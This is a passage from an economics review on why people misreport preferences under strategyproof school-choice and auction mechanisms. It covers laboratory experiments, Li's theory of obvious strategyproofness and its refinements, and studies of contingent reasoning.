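The medical students misreported 23 percent of the time and the Essex parents 74 percent, although both groups faced deferred acceptance. The relationship between reasoning ability and misreporting also ran in opposite directions in the two groups.

| | Residency experiment | Parents experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Options to rank | 5 | 7 |
| Could participants shorten the list? | Yes | No |
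| Highest and lowest payments | $50 and $5 | £55 and £2 |
| Information about the odds | Own test score and the average score of those admitted to each programme | Number of people with higher priority at each school, and number whose favourite it was |
| Advice before the task | Most had received advice about the real match | The instructions explained the procedure but did not recommend honesty |
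| Misreported under deferred acceptance | 23% | 74% |
| People with higher reasoning scores | More honest | Less honest |

Differences in list length can't explain most of the gap between the parents' and the medical students' misreporting rates. A longer list does offer more chances to misreport, since swapping even the two least favourite schools counts. But about 43 percent of all parents using deferred acceptance didn't put their favourite school first, and that share alone is well above the medical students' rate for misreports of any kind.

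The size of the payments is also an unlikely explanation. The top prizes were similar, and halving the payments had no significant effect on the Essex students. Using parents as participants in Essex doesn't seem to have mattered much either, since students there did no better.

The information participants had may have mattered more. A medical student had one score that counted equally at all five programmes, but an Essex participant had a different priority at each school. She could see, for example, that 12 people were ahead of her for two seats at one school and nobody was ahead of her for four seats at another. Those numbers don't affect the best strategy under deferred acceptance, but seeing them can tempt people to calculate their chances and move the hopeless schools down. Some of the resulting misreports probably lost participants almost nothing, whereas every misreport in the residency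 task lowered a student's expected earnings at least slightly.

Most of the medical students had also received advice about ranking programmes, and they had just used the same algorithm for real. The website's advice can't account for the whole difference, because even among students who had not received it, only about 28 percent misreported. But many of those students had received advice from their medical schools or other sources. Neither experiment varied information and training separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

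Training might also explain the reversal on ability. Able medical students may have been better at learning and remembering the correct advice. The Essex participants had to work out a strategy themselves, and the more able ones may have looked harder for a clever one. Across all the Essex groups, each additional correct answer on a 12-question block of Raven's matrices was associated with about 10 percent lower odds of honesty. For parents under deferred acceptance alone, the result was only borderline significant. Parents with higher scores still got slightly better schools under deferred acceptance, which suggests that their additional misreports were mostly harmless.

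## Laboratory experiments with assigned preferences

Chen and Sönmez recruited 432 participants at the University of Michigan for their 2006 study, which set the pattern for the residency and Essex experiments. Groups of 36 competed for 36 seats at seven schools, two small and five larger. Each participant "lived" in the district of one school and had priority there, and a lottery settled the remaining priorities. Participants knew how much they would be paid for a seat at each school, but not how much others would be paid. After hearing the instructions, they had 15 minutes to submit a single list, with no practice round.

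Each group used immediate acceptance, deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. In half the groups, payments ranged from $16 down to $2, and the experimenters made preferences realistic by having most people favour the two small schools. In the other half, payments were random whole numbers from $1 to $16.

| Procedure | Honest lists, realistic preferences | Honest lists, random preferences |
|---|---|---|
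| Immediate acceptance | 14% | 28% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72% | 56% |
| Top trading cycles | 50% | 43% |

Under the two strategyproof procedures, Chen and Sönmez counted a list as honest if it matched the participant's assigned preferences down to her district school, because she was guaranteed a seat there and the order of the schools below it could not affect her assignment. Under immediate acceptance, they usually required the whole list to match, which probably slightly exaggerates the gap in honesty between the procedures. But most of the gap is real, since about two-thirds of participants under immediate acceptance moved their district school up the list, as advice in Boston and other cities recommended.

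Under immediate acceptance, participants whose favourite school was small were less likely to rank schools honestly than those whose favourite was large. These groups did not differ in honesty under the other two procedures, where ranking a competitive school first carries no risk. Even so, 28 percent of participants misreported under deferred acceptance with realistic preferences, and most of them moved a small, popular school down their list.

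Because the experimenters knew the participants' true preferences, they could also check a statistic that school districts often publish, the share of students who get their first choice. Under immediate acceptance, 71 percent of participants got the school they listed first, but only 29 percent got the school that paid them most.

### Why the rates vary so much

In later experiments, honesty under strategyproof procedures has ranged from 22 percent, among the Essex students, to 96 percent, in Pais and Pintér's *School Choice and Information* (2006), where participants ranked only three schools. Rates tend to be lower when there are more schools. This may be partly because someone who ranks three schools at random has a one in six chance of being honest, but with seven schools the chance is one in 5,040. Rates also depend on how researchers define honesty. In Essex, swapping the two worst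 schools made a list dishonest, whereas Chen and Sönmez would often have ignored the swap.

Pais and Pintér also varied what participants knew about each other. Guillen and Veszteg (2021) list the results in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*. When people knew only their own payments, 96 percent reported their preferences honestly under top trading cycles and 82 percent did under deferred acceptance. When they knew everyone's preferences and priorities, the figures fell to 87 and 67 percent, although the extra information does not change the best strategy under either procedure.

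More surprisingly, 87 percent of participants with no information about others were honest under immediate acceptance, slightly more than under deferred acceptance, even though honesty is not safe under the immediate rule. With full information, the rate fell to 47 percent. People who have nothing to base a strategy on seem to report honestly whatever the rule. Freer and colleagues describe another case in which strategyproofness did not produce more honesty. In a 2024 experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, 67 percent of reports were honest under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which is not strategyproof, and only 44 percent under the ordinary version.

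Simplicity and repetition may help people report honestly. In *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting* (Featherstone and Niederle, 2016), groups of five competed for places at three schools over many rounds, with feedback. When everyone had the same preferences, about 80 percent were honest under deferred acceptance in the last five rounds. But the experimenters had named the schools "Best", "Second" and "Third", so the honest order was also the most natural one to write down.

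Which of the two strategyproof procedures produces more honesty also varies between experiments. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, repeated the original experiment with realistic preferences but told participants everyone's preferences. This time participants submitted honest lists more often under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance.

### Honest lists without understanding

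A participant who doesn't understand the procedure can still report her preferences truthfully by copying the schools from her payment table in order. To find out how many people do this, Guillen and Veszteg built versions of deferred acceptance and top trading cycles in which copying the table is a mistake.

In these reversed procedures, the computer sends a student's first application to the school at the bottom of her list and then works upwards. Her dominant strategy is therefore to submit her true ranking in reverse order, with her favourite school last. The instructions were almost identical to the ordinary ones, with "lowest" in place of "highest".

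The 209 participants were students at Waseda University in Tokyo, and each faced one of the four procedures. They ranked four schools, worth between 50 yen and 1,000 yen (about $9), and had priority at their second-best school. Their three rivals were computer players, so nobody could have misreported out of consideration for other participants.

| Procedure | Submitted the true order | Played the dominant strategy |
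|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 68% | 68% |
| Reversed deferred acceptance | 31% | 16% |
| Top trading cycles | 46% | 46% |
| Reversed top trading cycles | 22% | 26% |

Freer and colleagues cite this study for an honesty rate of 16 percent, but that figure is the share of people who reversed their lists. In the same group, 31 percent were honest, even though honesty was the wrong strategy for them. If the same share of people copy the table under the ordinary rules, they account for about half of the honest lists there.

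Participants' other answers support this interpretation. Before submitting their lists, they could earn money by working out the result of a small example. Under top trading cycles, only 2 of 56 people got it right, yet 46 percent then submitted an honest list. Afterwards, Guillen and Veszteg asked everyone whether they would reconsider if they knew each computer player's favourite school. The correct answer is no under all four procedures, but 49 percent of those who had played the dominant strategy said yes. Only 14 of the 209 participants both played the dominant strategy and answered this and two similar questions as someone who understood the game would.

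The reversal is a harsh test, however. The boxes on the screen were still labeled "first school", "second school" and so on, and a participant who skimmed past the word "lowest" would look just like one who had not thought about strategy. Participants also rated reversed top trading cycles as harder than the ordinary version. But 71 percent solved the example under reversed deferred acceptance, compared with 64 percent under the ordinary procedure, so most people could follow the reversed rules when they tried. The experiment probably underestimates how many people understand the ordinary procedures, but it is hard to believe that most of the honest participants understood them. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, a 2024 laboratory study, likewise found that many people can learn to calculate the outcomes of deferred acceptance without understanding that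 honesty is best.

For a school district, parents who report truthfully by default are as good as parents who understand why they should, as long as they keep doing it. Guillen and Veszteg accept that real applicants who don't know how to strategise may tell the truth. But unlike a lab subject, a parent has no payment table to copy from, and other parents may tell her to do something cleverer.

### Information that should not matter

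*Not quite the best response* (Guillen and Hakimov, 2016) tested how learning what others are doing affects honest reporting. Participants ranked four schools under top trading cycles, against three computer players, and made two decisions at the same time. For one decision, they knew the computers' preferences and that the computers would report them honestly. For the other, they had only partial information about the computers' lists, which might be false.

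Honesty is the dominant strategy in both cases. In the first, 85 percent of participants were honest, but only 31 percent were honest in both. The same people made both decisions, so differences in ability or taste between two groups can't explain the drop. Guillen and Hakimov conclude that most participants were trying to respond to their rivals' behaviour and failing. Many of the 85 percent had apparently worked out that honesty was best in the first case without realising that it is always best.

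In an earlier working paper, *Monkey see, monkey do* (2014), Guillen and Hakimov found that people were honest less often when they had limited information about others' strategies than when they had full information or none. Perhaps participants with full information can check what each list would get them, and those with none have nothing to react to. Partial information gives participants a reason to adjust their lists but no reliable way to work out how.

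The participants may also have taken the information as a hint. When an experimenter tells people how their rivals behave and asks for a second decision alongside the first, they may think the two answers are supposed to differ. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about people who receive no such information. The problem matters less for real admissions, where parents exchange rumours about what other families are listing and may well assume that the rumours are useful.

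### Bids and asking prices

Experimenters can assign preferences over goods by telling each bidder how much money she will receive if she wins. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin did this in a 1987 study, and participants in their second-price auctions kept bidding more than the object was worth to them. Chen and Sönmez saw a parallel with their own results for top trading cycles, and noted that few participants in auction experiments work out the dominant strategy.

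Overbidding is an understandable error because a higher bid improves the chance of winning without setting the price, so bidding a little extra seems to cost nothing. It may also lose money so rarely that a bidder goes through many auctions without learning that it is a mistake.

Overbidding is also hard to explain by caution alone because, unlike people who move popular schools down their lists, overbidders ask for too much rather than too little. Both groups may be following rules that work in more familiar settings, where it makes sense not to waste an application on a long shot and to bid more if you want to win.

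Enjoyment of winning is unlikely to be the main cause of overbidding. A bidder's assigned value does not include this enjoyment, so someone who enjoys winning enough might sensibly bid more than that value. But winning should be just as enjoyable when the price rises step by step and bidders choose when to drop out, and Kagel and colleagues found that prices in that kind of auction came close to the predicted level.

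In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) left almost no room for differences in taste. They gave each participant a card that she could exchange for $2 and asked her to name a price at which she would sell it instead. Another price had already been drawn at random but was hidden from her. If it was higher than her asking price, she sold the card at the hidden price. Otherwise she kept the card and exchanged it for $2.

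The best asking price is $2, which is what a participant gets if she doesn't sell. If she asks for $4 and the hidden price is $3, she misses the sale and gets $2 instead of $3. Asking for more can never raise the amount she receives, because a sale pays the hidden price. Most participants still asked for a different amount.

Cason and Plott argue that many of them mistook the task for an ordinary sale, in which the seller receives the price she names. Suppose the hidden price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $6. In an ordinary sale, asking for $4 would then give the seller a one-in-three chance of making $2 more than the card is worth, and no other price would give her a better average gain. A seller who misunderstood the task in this way would therefore have good reason to ask for $4.

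Nobody has a sentimental reason to value a $2 card at $4. If the experimenters had used a coffee mug instead, a high asking price might have looked like a sign that people grow attached to things they own. Cason and Plott argue more generally that researchers who don't know the true value can easily mistake a misunderstanding for an unusual preference.

### What assigned preferences leave out

Laboratory experiments can count misreports exactly, but the misreporting rate depends too much on the set-up to forecast the rate in any real school system. It can vary from 22 to 96 percent with the number of schools, the information participants have and the procedure. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the one between ordinary and reversed deferred acceptance, are more reliable because most of the set-up stays the same.

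Laboratory participants also rank unfamiliar options. A parent may have visited the schools on her list and thought about them for months, while a participant learns what "school C" is worth from a table. The table makes it easier to rank the schools honestly, since the participant doesn't have to work out what she wants. But it may also make the task feel like a puzzle with a trick to find, and a parent choosing between schools she knows may be less inclined to look for a trick.

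The stakes in these experiments are also small, and people might think harder about a real school place. Still, some Hungarian applicants gave up thousands of dollars by misreporting their preferences, so high stakes do not eliminate the problem.

It is harder to tell whether experience makes participants more honest. Bó and Hakimov had participants rank eight schools under deferred acceptance 20 times, and the rate of honest rankings rose from 38 percent in the first five rounds to 56 percent in the last five. In an experiment by Chen and Kesten with six schools, honesty fell with experience, though participants knew everyone's preferences and most of their false lists did not leave them worse off. Rees-Jones and Shorrer review the laboratory evidence and conclude that misreporting persists despite advice, training and experience. Most families go through a school match only once or twice,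 so they have little chance to learn from experience anyway.

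## Theory: why a dominant strategy can be hard to see

In theory, a sealed second-price auction and an auction with a steadily rising price are the same problem. Bidding $10 in the first has the same result, against the same rivals, as planning to drop out at $10 in the second. Yet participants in Kagel and colleagues' experiments kept overbidding in the sealed auction and came close to the dominant strategy in the rising-price auction. Honesty is dominant in both, so dominance can't explain the difference. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard that, of the two, only the rising-price auction meets.

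### Comparing the worst with the best

To check that honesty is dominant, a participant has to hold fixed what everyone else does, compare her options in that case, and then repeat the comparison for every other case. Let s be the honest strategy, s′ an alternative, r everything outside her control (her rivals' choices and luck), and u her payoff. Dominance requires that, for every s′,

u(s, r) ≥ u(s′, r) for every r.

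The same r appears on both sides. Li calls s obviously dominant if, for every s′ and at every point where the two strategies first call for different choices,

lowest possible u(s, r) ≥ highest possible u(s′, r′).

Here r and r′ vary separately over everything that could still happen from that point on, so the worst result of staying honest must be at least as good as the best result of departing from honesty. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

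Li gives the example of a bidder who values an object at $10 and considers bidding $11. In the sealed auction, the two strategies diverge as soon as she writes down a number. If she bids $11, the best result is that her rivals bid next to nothing and she gains almost $10. If she bids $10, the worst result is that she wins nothing. Honesty therefore fails the test. These two results assume different rival bids, and the honest bid would also have won against the low ones, but she can only see this by comparing her two bids while holding her rivals' bids fixed.

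In a clock auction, the price starts low and rises, and at each price every bidder either stays in or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the current price. If the object is worth $10 to a bidder, honesty means staying in below $10 and leaving at $10. At $6, leaving gives her nothing, and the worst that can happen if she stays until $10 is that she also gets nothing. At $10, leaving gives her nothing, and staying can at best win her the object for what it is worth to her. So at every price, the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. A bidder who plans to leave at $11 behaves exactly like an honest one until the price reaches $10, and by then neither can win the object at a very low price.

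Serial dictatorship shows the same contrast. If participants take turns choosing from what is left, each gets whatever she picks, so picking her favourite is obviously best. If they submit ranked lists beforehand, an honest list could leave someone with her third choice, while ranking her second choice first could get her that second choice.

Whether a dominant strategy is obvious therefore depends on how people take part as well as on the outcome. This complicates a standard shortcut, the revelation principle. As *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains, the principle lets theorists limit their study to mechanisms in which participants report their private information directly. But when a sealed-bid auction replaces a clock auction, honesty remains dominant without being obviously dominant.

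### A person who cannot reason case by case

Li also proved that the worst-against-best test exactly matches a particular mental limitation. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to D. Playing left gets you A or C, and playing right gets you B or D, depending on what another player does. If one of her choices gives you A for left and B for right, and the other gives you C for left and D for right, left is dominant. But if one of her choices gives you C for left and B for right, left is not dominant, because right is better in that case.

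Someone who knows the possible results of each action, but not which result it would lead to in each case, can't tell these two games apart. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if it is dominant in every game that such a person might confuse with the real one.

To such a person, a second-price auction looks like a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. But in a third-price auction, it can make sense to bid more than the object is worth to her. An auction with a rising clock prevents this confusion.

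An obviously dominant strategy does not protect people from every kind of mistake. Many of Cason and Plott's sellers seem to have thought they would receive the price they named, so they were wrong about which results were possible. Li's theorem assumes that people know the possible results and fail only to connect each one to the circumstances that produce it.

Many other theories of limited reasoning assume that people understand the rules but misjudge their rivals. Li points out that these theories predict hardly any mistakes under a strategyproof mechanism, because a dominant strategy is best whatever a person believes about their rivals. If participants care only about their payments, their misreports must come largely from trouble understanding the rules.

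### Why stable matching fails the test

Few procedures meet Li's standard of obvious strategyproofness. Li proved that every obviously strategyproof procedure for selling a single object is essentially a generalised clock auction, possibly with different prices for different bidders. Top trading cycles has no obviously strategyproof version when three or more participants each start with one object to trade.

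Deferred acceptance is not obviously strategyproof in general either. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) proved this in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* for every procedure that always produces a stable match, meaning one where every student is at her favourite among the schools that would admit her.

Their proof needs only three students and three schools with one seat each. School X gives priority in the order Ann, Ben, Cal; Y in the order Ben, Cal, Ann; and Z in the order Cal, Ann, Ben. Each student has one of two possible preference orders. Ann's is either Y, X, Z or Z, Y, X.

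Deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is strategyproof for students, so any successful procedure must reach the same assignments. The organiser may ask whatever he likes in whatever order, but at some point he must ask one of the students a first question that separates her two possible orders. The example is symmetrical, so suppose he asks Ann. She has learned nothing yet about Ben's and Cal's preferences. Her true order is Y, X, Z, and two of the cases she might face are these:

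| Ben's and Cal's preferences | Ann's school if she is honest | Ann's school if she claims Z, Y, X |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: Z, Y, X; Cal: Y, X, Z | X (her second choice) | Z (her third choice) |
| Ben: X, Z, Y; Cal: X, Z, Y | Y (her first choice) | Y (her first choice) |

In each row, Ann does at least as well by being honest as by misreporting. But she can get Y by misreporting in the second case, and she prefers Y to the X she would get by being honest in the first. Honesty therefore fails the test at the first question that matters, and it would also fail if the organiser started with Ben or Cal.

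Allowing more preference orders doesn't help, because a procedure that is obviously strategyproof for a wide range of preferences is also obviously strategyproof for any narrower range. Larger markets don't help either. If a market contains three schools that rank three students in this circular way, no stable procedure is obviously strategyproof for all three students. A large market with random priorities almost certainly contains such a group.

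Some priority structures avoid the problem. If every school ranks students in the same order, for example by one exam score, students can simply choose in turn. Markets with two students and two schools also avoid it.

More generally, an obviously strategyproof procedure exists whenever priorities are acyclical. This means that if one school ranks student A above B and B above C, no other school ranks C above A. With one seat per school, at most two students then have top priority anywhere. If they are Ann and Ben, the organiser can ask Ann whether her favourite is one of the schools that rank her first. If it is, she takes it. If not, she loses nothing by saying so, because she can still have one of those schools later. The organiser then asks Ben the same question.

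Acyclical priorities are sufficient but not necessary. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski give a cyclical example that also works, but leave open exactly which priorities work. Systems that favour siblings or nearby families are unlikely to qualify, because different schools favour different students.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggest that better explanations may therefore be unable to prevent the mistakes seen in real matches. That goes further than their theorem, which covers only people who can't reason case by case at all. Other people might manage some of that reasoning, or see in another way that honesty is safe.

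### How far ahead a person must plan

Li's standard may also count too many strategies as obvious. If White can force a win in chess, a winning strategy is obviously dominant by this standard, because its worst result is a win, which is also the best possible result. But players wouldn't find it obvious. The standard assumes that a person who can't work through her opponents' moves can still plan all of her own.

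In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) relax that assumption by supposing that a person plans only a certain number of her own future moves and may revise the plan later. An action meets their standard if its worst possible result under her plan, whatever happens after the planned moves, is at least as good as the best possible result of any other action. If she can plan all her future moves, this standard is the same as Li's.

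The clock auction still passes the test even if the bidder can plan only one move ahead. At $6, she can stay in and plan to leave at the next price. At worst she gets nothing, the same as if she left now. At the next price, she can make the same plan again.

If she can't plan ahead at all, the clock auction fails the test. She can't count on herself to leave in time, so staying could end with her paying more than $10, while leaving gives up the chance of a bargain. A fixed take-it-or-leave-it price still passes, because she makes only one decision. Pycia and Troyan suggest that this helps explain why fixed prices are so common.

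One-step planning also excludes some strange allocation procedures that meet Li's standard. In one of their examples, two people divide 100 objects by taking turns to claim an object or pass. The first person wants object 100 most and object 1 second. She is offered object 1 first and should pass, but she may then have to wait through dozens of moves before she can claim object 100 or go back to object 1.

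Stricter standards leave designers with fewer options. A clock can give an object to whoever values it most, but fixed prices can't guarantee that.

### Ranking the procedures that fail

A pass-or-fail test gives little help in choosing between procedures that all fail, as stable procedures generally do. Nagel and Saitto's *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* instead ranks all strategyproof mechanisms by how much case-by-case reasoning they require.

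In a simplified account of the measure, Zhang first treats a participant's consecutive decisions as one if the participant learns nothing relevant between them. Zhang then removes any action whose best possible payoff is no higher than the worst possible payoff of another remaining action. The mechanism's complexity is the largest number of actions left at any decision, for any participant and any preferences.

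In Zhang's whole-dollar auction, bids run from zero to $7, and the object is worth $3.50 to the bidder. She can rule out a bid of zero, which never wins because a tie means no sale. She can't rule out any of the other seven bids, because each could win the object for nothing.

The ranking agrees with the standards of Li and of Pycia and Troyan but makes finer distinctions. Nagel and Saitto also applied it to auctions of several identical items and found that the Ausubel auction is the simplest way to produce the standard efficient outcome. In that auction, the price rises and bidders gradually secure items as their rivals reduce their demands.

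However, the simplest procedure is not always the best. Nagel and Saitto (2025) show in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* that organisers often have to hide participants' earlier moves from one another to keep honesty dominant. They argue that a more open procedure can make behaviour more predictable, even if honesty is no longer dominant. Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024) show that an organiser can sometimes do better with a procedure that confuses participants, no matter how they resolve their confusion.

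### Finding the best bid by small steps

All of these standards compare a worst case with a best case. Zhang proposes an alternative in which a participant compares each strategy only with its neighbours.

In the whole-dollar auction, comparing the best bid, $4, with $7 means checking three rival bids, but comparing it with $5 means checking only one. The results differ only if the highest rival bid is $4, in which case the $5 bid wins the auction but loses 50 cents, while the $4 bid ties and costs nothing. Similarly, bids of $4 and $3 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is $3, in which case the $4 bid wins and gains 50 cents.

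Raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes the payoff only if the highest rival bid is b, and the change is then 3.50 − b. Raising the bid therefore helps when b is below the object's value and hurts when b is above it. A bidder who starts at $7 can improve her bid by lowering it a dollar at a time to $4, and one who starts at zero can raise hers to $4 in the same way.

A participant can try to improve a strategy in small steps, each time switching to a neighbouring strategy that is never worse and sometimes better. Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if these steps always end at a dominant strategy, wherever the participant starts. The property depends on which strategies count as neighbours. For ranked lists, Zhang counts two lists as neighbours if swapping two adjacent entries turns one into the other.

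Deferred acceptance passes this test if every swap of two adjacent schools in a participant's ranking could affect her result. Such a swap either leaves her assignment unchanged or replaces one of the two schools with the other, so she only has to ask which of them she prefers. By repeatedly correcting adjacent pairs, she arrives at her true ranking.

This shortcut has two difficulties. Someone who knows that a school will reject her may see no gain in moving it to its proper place, so she may stop before reaching her true ranking. More seriously, she has to know that a swap can't affect which of the other schools she gets. Under serial dictatorship, this follows directly from the rules. Under deferred acceptance, as Zhang acknowledges, it follows from strategyproofness, which is what the applicant was trying to see, so a parent reading the rules might never find the shortcut.

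### Where obviousness and difficulty part

Zhang uses three games to argue that the worst-against-best standards are poor measures of difficulty. In the first, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives her own number plus, say, 20 times the other player's. Picking 10 is clearly best, since each step up adds one to a player's payoff whatever the other does. But picking 10 could give her as little as 10, while picking 0 could give her as much as 200. The game therefore fails Li's test, and all 11 numbers survive under Nagel and Saitto's measure.

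Letting the players move in turn doesn't solve the problem when the multiplier is 20, because no version of that game is obviously strategyproof. If the multiplier were 1, a version in which the players take turns raising their numbers would be obviously strategyproof, even though the reasoning behind picking 10 is the same in both games.

A Sudoku that offers a prize only for a correct solution passes even the strictest of Pycia and Troyan's tests and gets the lowest possible complexity score, because the player has no opponent, faces no uncertainty, and can get nothing better than the prize. It is still hard because she has to search for the solution. Small improvements don't help, because correcting one of two wrong cells still earns nothing. Similarly, correcting one of two bad moves in chess may not be enough to win.

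| Procedure or game | Obviously strategyproof? | Passes with no planning ahead? | Do small improvements lead to the best strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price auction | No | No | Yes |
| Rising clock | Yes | Not in general | Yes, comparing adjacent exit prices |
| Deferred acceptance | Not in general | Not in general | Yes, if every adjacent swap could matter |
| Pick-a-number game | No | No | Yes |
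| Chess, if White can force a win | Yes, for White | No | No |
| Sudoku with one solution | Yes | Yes | No |

Chess and Sudoku barely weaken Li's standard as a guide for auctions or school choice, where the honest strategy is usually easy to state but hard to justify. The pick-a-number game is a stronger objection because it suggests that a procedure can fail the standard and still be easy. But Zhang calls the game easy because the argument for picking 10 is short, and people may not notice an argument even if it is short.

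### What theory can settle without data

Theorems can show which procedures could be simple for someone with a particular limitation. For example, designers can know without running an experiment that no set of questions will make stable matching obviously strategyproof in general. But a theorem can't show how many people have that limitation, or whether it causes them to misreport their preferences.

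The clock auction removes the need for case-by-case reasoning, and it also makes the bidder decide at each price whether to leave now or one step later, which is Zhang's comparison between neighbouring bids. Experiments have found more honest play in clock auctions, as both accounts predict.

The theories also do little to predict which mistakes people will make. In the sealed auction, a bidder who values the object at $10 could win it for almost nothing by bidding either $9 or $11, so Li's test gives no reason to expect overbidding rather than underbidding. Zhang acknowledges that local improvement doesn't either. These standards also don't explain why medical students with low assigned scores misreported more than those with high ones, since all of them faced the same procedure.

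Experiments can test the measures against each other where they differ. Gagnon-Bartsch's *Define Obvious*, an experiment still in progress, makes small changes to the rising-price auction so that competing measures rate the simplicity of each version differently, and examines how often people play the dominant strategy.

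## Experiments on reasoning about cases that may not arise

Li's standard and most of its successors assume that people have trouble with case-by-case reasoning, which economists call contingent reasoning. A school match is a poor place to test this assumption, since applicants may also misreport because they misread the rules, guess badly about other applicants or dislike being refused. Several economists have therefore used much smaller tasks, in which people face computers that follow known rules.

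### A vote that matters only in a tie

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, asked participants at New York University to vote on the colour of a hidden ball drawn from a jar of ten red and blue balls. Each participant knew how many balls of each colour were in the jar. She and two computers each voted, and she earned $2 if the majority chose the right colour.

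The computers could see the ball, and both voted Red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted Blue with a stated probability, say 50 percent, and otherwise voted Red. The participant's best vote is always Blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red, because her vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue.

Finding the right vote takes no calculation, but by the 40th round only 19 percent of participants who got no feedback had settled on it, compared with 47 percent of those who learned the result after every round. Most of the others voted for the more common colour in the jar, or for the colour the computers were more likely to choose.

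Another 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. In two test rounds where the computers had disagreed, 78 percent voted correctly both times. Esponda and Vespa later asked the same people to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21 percent gave the right advice, even after 93 rounds. They didn't think of the disagreement when they had to imagine it. Misunderstanding the rules can't explain the drop, because most of them had voted correctly when they saw the computers disagree.

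Hints did little to improve people's votes. Esponda and Vespa asked participants in the original version whether their vote could change the majority if the ball was red. Of the 76 people who had been voting badly, 62 correctly answered no, but only five of the 76 then began to vote well. A written explanation of the best vote helped more, raising the share of good voters among those without feedback from 28 to 57 percent. Even then, many people got the explanation's own example right but failed when the experimenters swapped the colours.

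### Buying a firm of unknown value

A second task separates the difficulty of imagining cases from the difficulty of doing arithmetic. *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) adapted it from earlier research. A firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. The buyer names a price without knowing the firm's value. A computer plays the owner and sells if the price is at least the firm's value to the owner.

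Only two prices make sense, because at any other price the buyer either gets nothing or pays more than she needs to. If she offers 20, only the owner of the cheap firm accepts. That firm is worth 30 to her, so she gains 10. If she offers 120, she gains 60 on the expensive firm, which is worth 180 to her, but loses 90 on the cheap one.

Another version removes all uncertainty: there are two firms, one of each value, and the buyer offers both owners the same price.

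| Price | One firm, value unknown | Two firms, one of each value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gain 10 or nothing (average gain 5) | Gain 10 |
| 120 | Gain 60 or lose 90 (average loss 15) | Lose 30 |

The experimenters doubled the payments in the one-firm version, so each price earned the same on average in both versions. They recruited online workers, 188 for the uncertain version and 183 for the certain one, and changed the firms' values from round to round. In the first 20 rounds, the lower value was the better price. In the last five, the higher value was better because the two values were close together (for example, 50 and 54). The experimenters counted a participant as maximising her earnings only if she offered the lower value in rounds 16 to 20 and the higher value in rounds 21 to 25.

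By this measure, 19.7 percent of participants maximised their earnings when the firm's value was uncertain, and 41.5 percent did when there were two firms. Even in a third group, who bought one firm at a time and knew its value, only 62.6 percent consistently offered exactly what the firm was worth to its owner.

Dealing with two values instead of one therefore lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points, which Martínez-Marquina and colleagues attribute to computational complexity. Making the value uncertain lowered it by another 22 points, about half of the total drop. In a second sample, uncertainty accounted for about 40 percent of the drop.

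The second drop can't be due to arithmetic, because both versions involve the same two prices, two values, and gains and losses. But a buyer facing two firms has to count both the gain and the loss to work out what a price of 120 will earn her, while a buyer facing one uncertain firm can stop after working out that she might gain 60.

The advice participants wrote for future players fits this account. In the two-firm version, 52.5 percent mentioned the outcome of each price at each value, compared with 26.6 percent in the uncertain version. In both versions, people who mentioned all four outcomes were far more likely to choose well. Participants may have considered things they left out of their advice, so it is only a rough guide to their thinking.

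Most participants in the uncertain version showed no taste for gambling that might explain an offer of 120 for the uncertain firm. When the experimenters offered them the same gambles directly, without any firms, 69 percent never chose the risky one. The gap between the two versions also appeared in the last five rounds, where the higher price was better whatever a person felt about risk. In those rounds, 65 percent chose well with two firms and 48 percent with one.

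The result also fits Li's theory, since the best price is obviously dominant with two firms but not with one. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues doubt that the theory fully explains the result, because Li assumes that people know all the possible outcomes, and many buyers in their experiment seem never to have considered some of them.

The benefit of certainty was smaller in another task. Participants guessed the colour of a box when, for example, six of ten boxes were green and four were red. The best strategy is to guess green every time, but many people split their guesses 60 to 40. When the guess applied to all ten boxes instead of one drawn at random, the share who consistently chose the best strategy rose by about 10 percentage points.

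People also seem to learn less from information they have to imagine. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) distinguishes between drawing conclusions from evidence that has not yet arrived and comparing several pieces of evidence that might arrive. The paper reports that people treat hypothetical evidence as less informative, and that the comparison is harder when the possible pieces of evidence are not symmetrical.

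### Testing the sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the sure-thing principle for choices like these. Suppose you would prefer A to B if some event happened, and the choice would make no difference if it didn't. Then you should prefer A to B before you know whether the event will happen. Savage thought hardly anyone would reject this principle.

*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) tested it on five well-known problems, including a second-price auction. The item was worth $5.50, and a participant who lost the auction received $3. Her only rival was a computer that was equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. She could bid any whole number of dollars from $1 to $8, so her bid mattered only if the computer bid $4.50. A bid of $5 or more would then win and leave her with $1 instead of $3.

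Some participants saw the auction in this standard form. Others learned what they would receive if the computer bid $0.50 or $8.50, and then chose a bid for the case where it bid $4.50. They still chose without knowing what the computer had bid. Overbidding fell from 32.3 percent in the standard form to 12.9 percent in the reworded one. The experimenters avoided auction language so that people would not confuse the task with a sale in which the winner pays her own bid.

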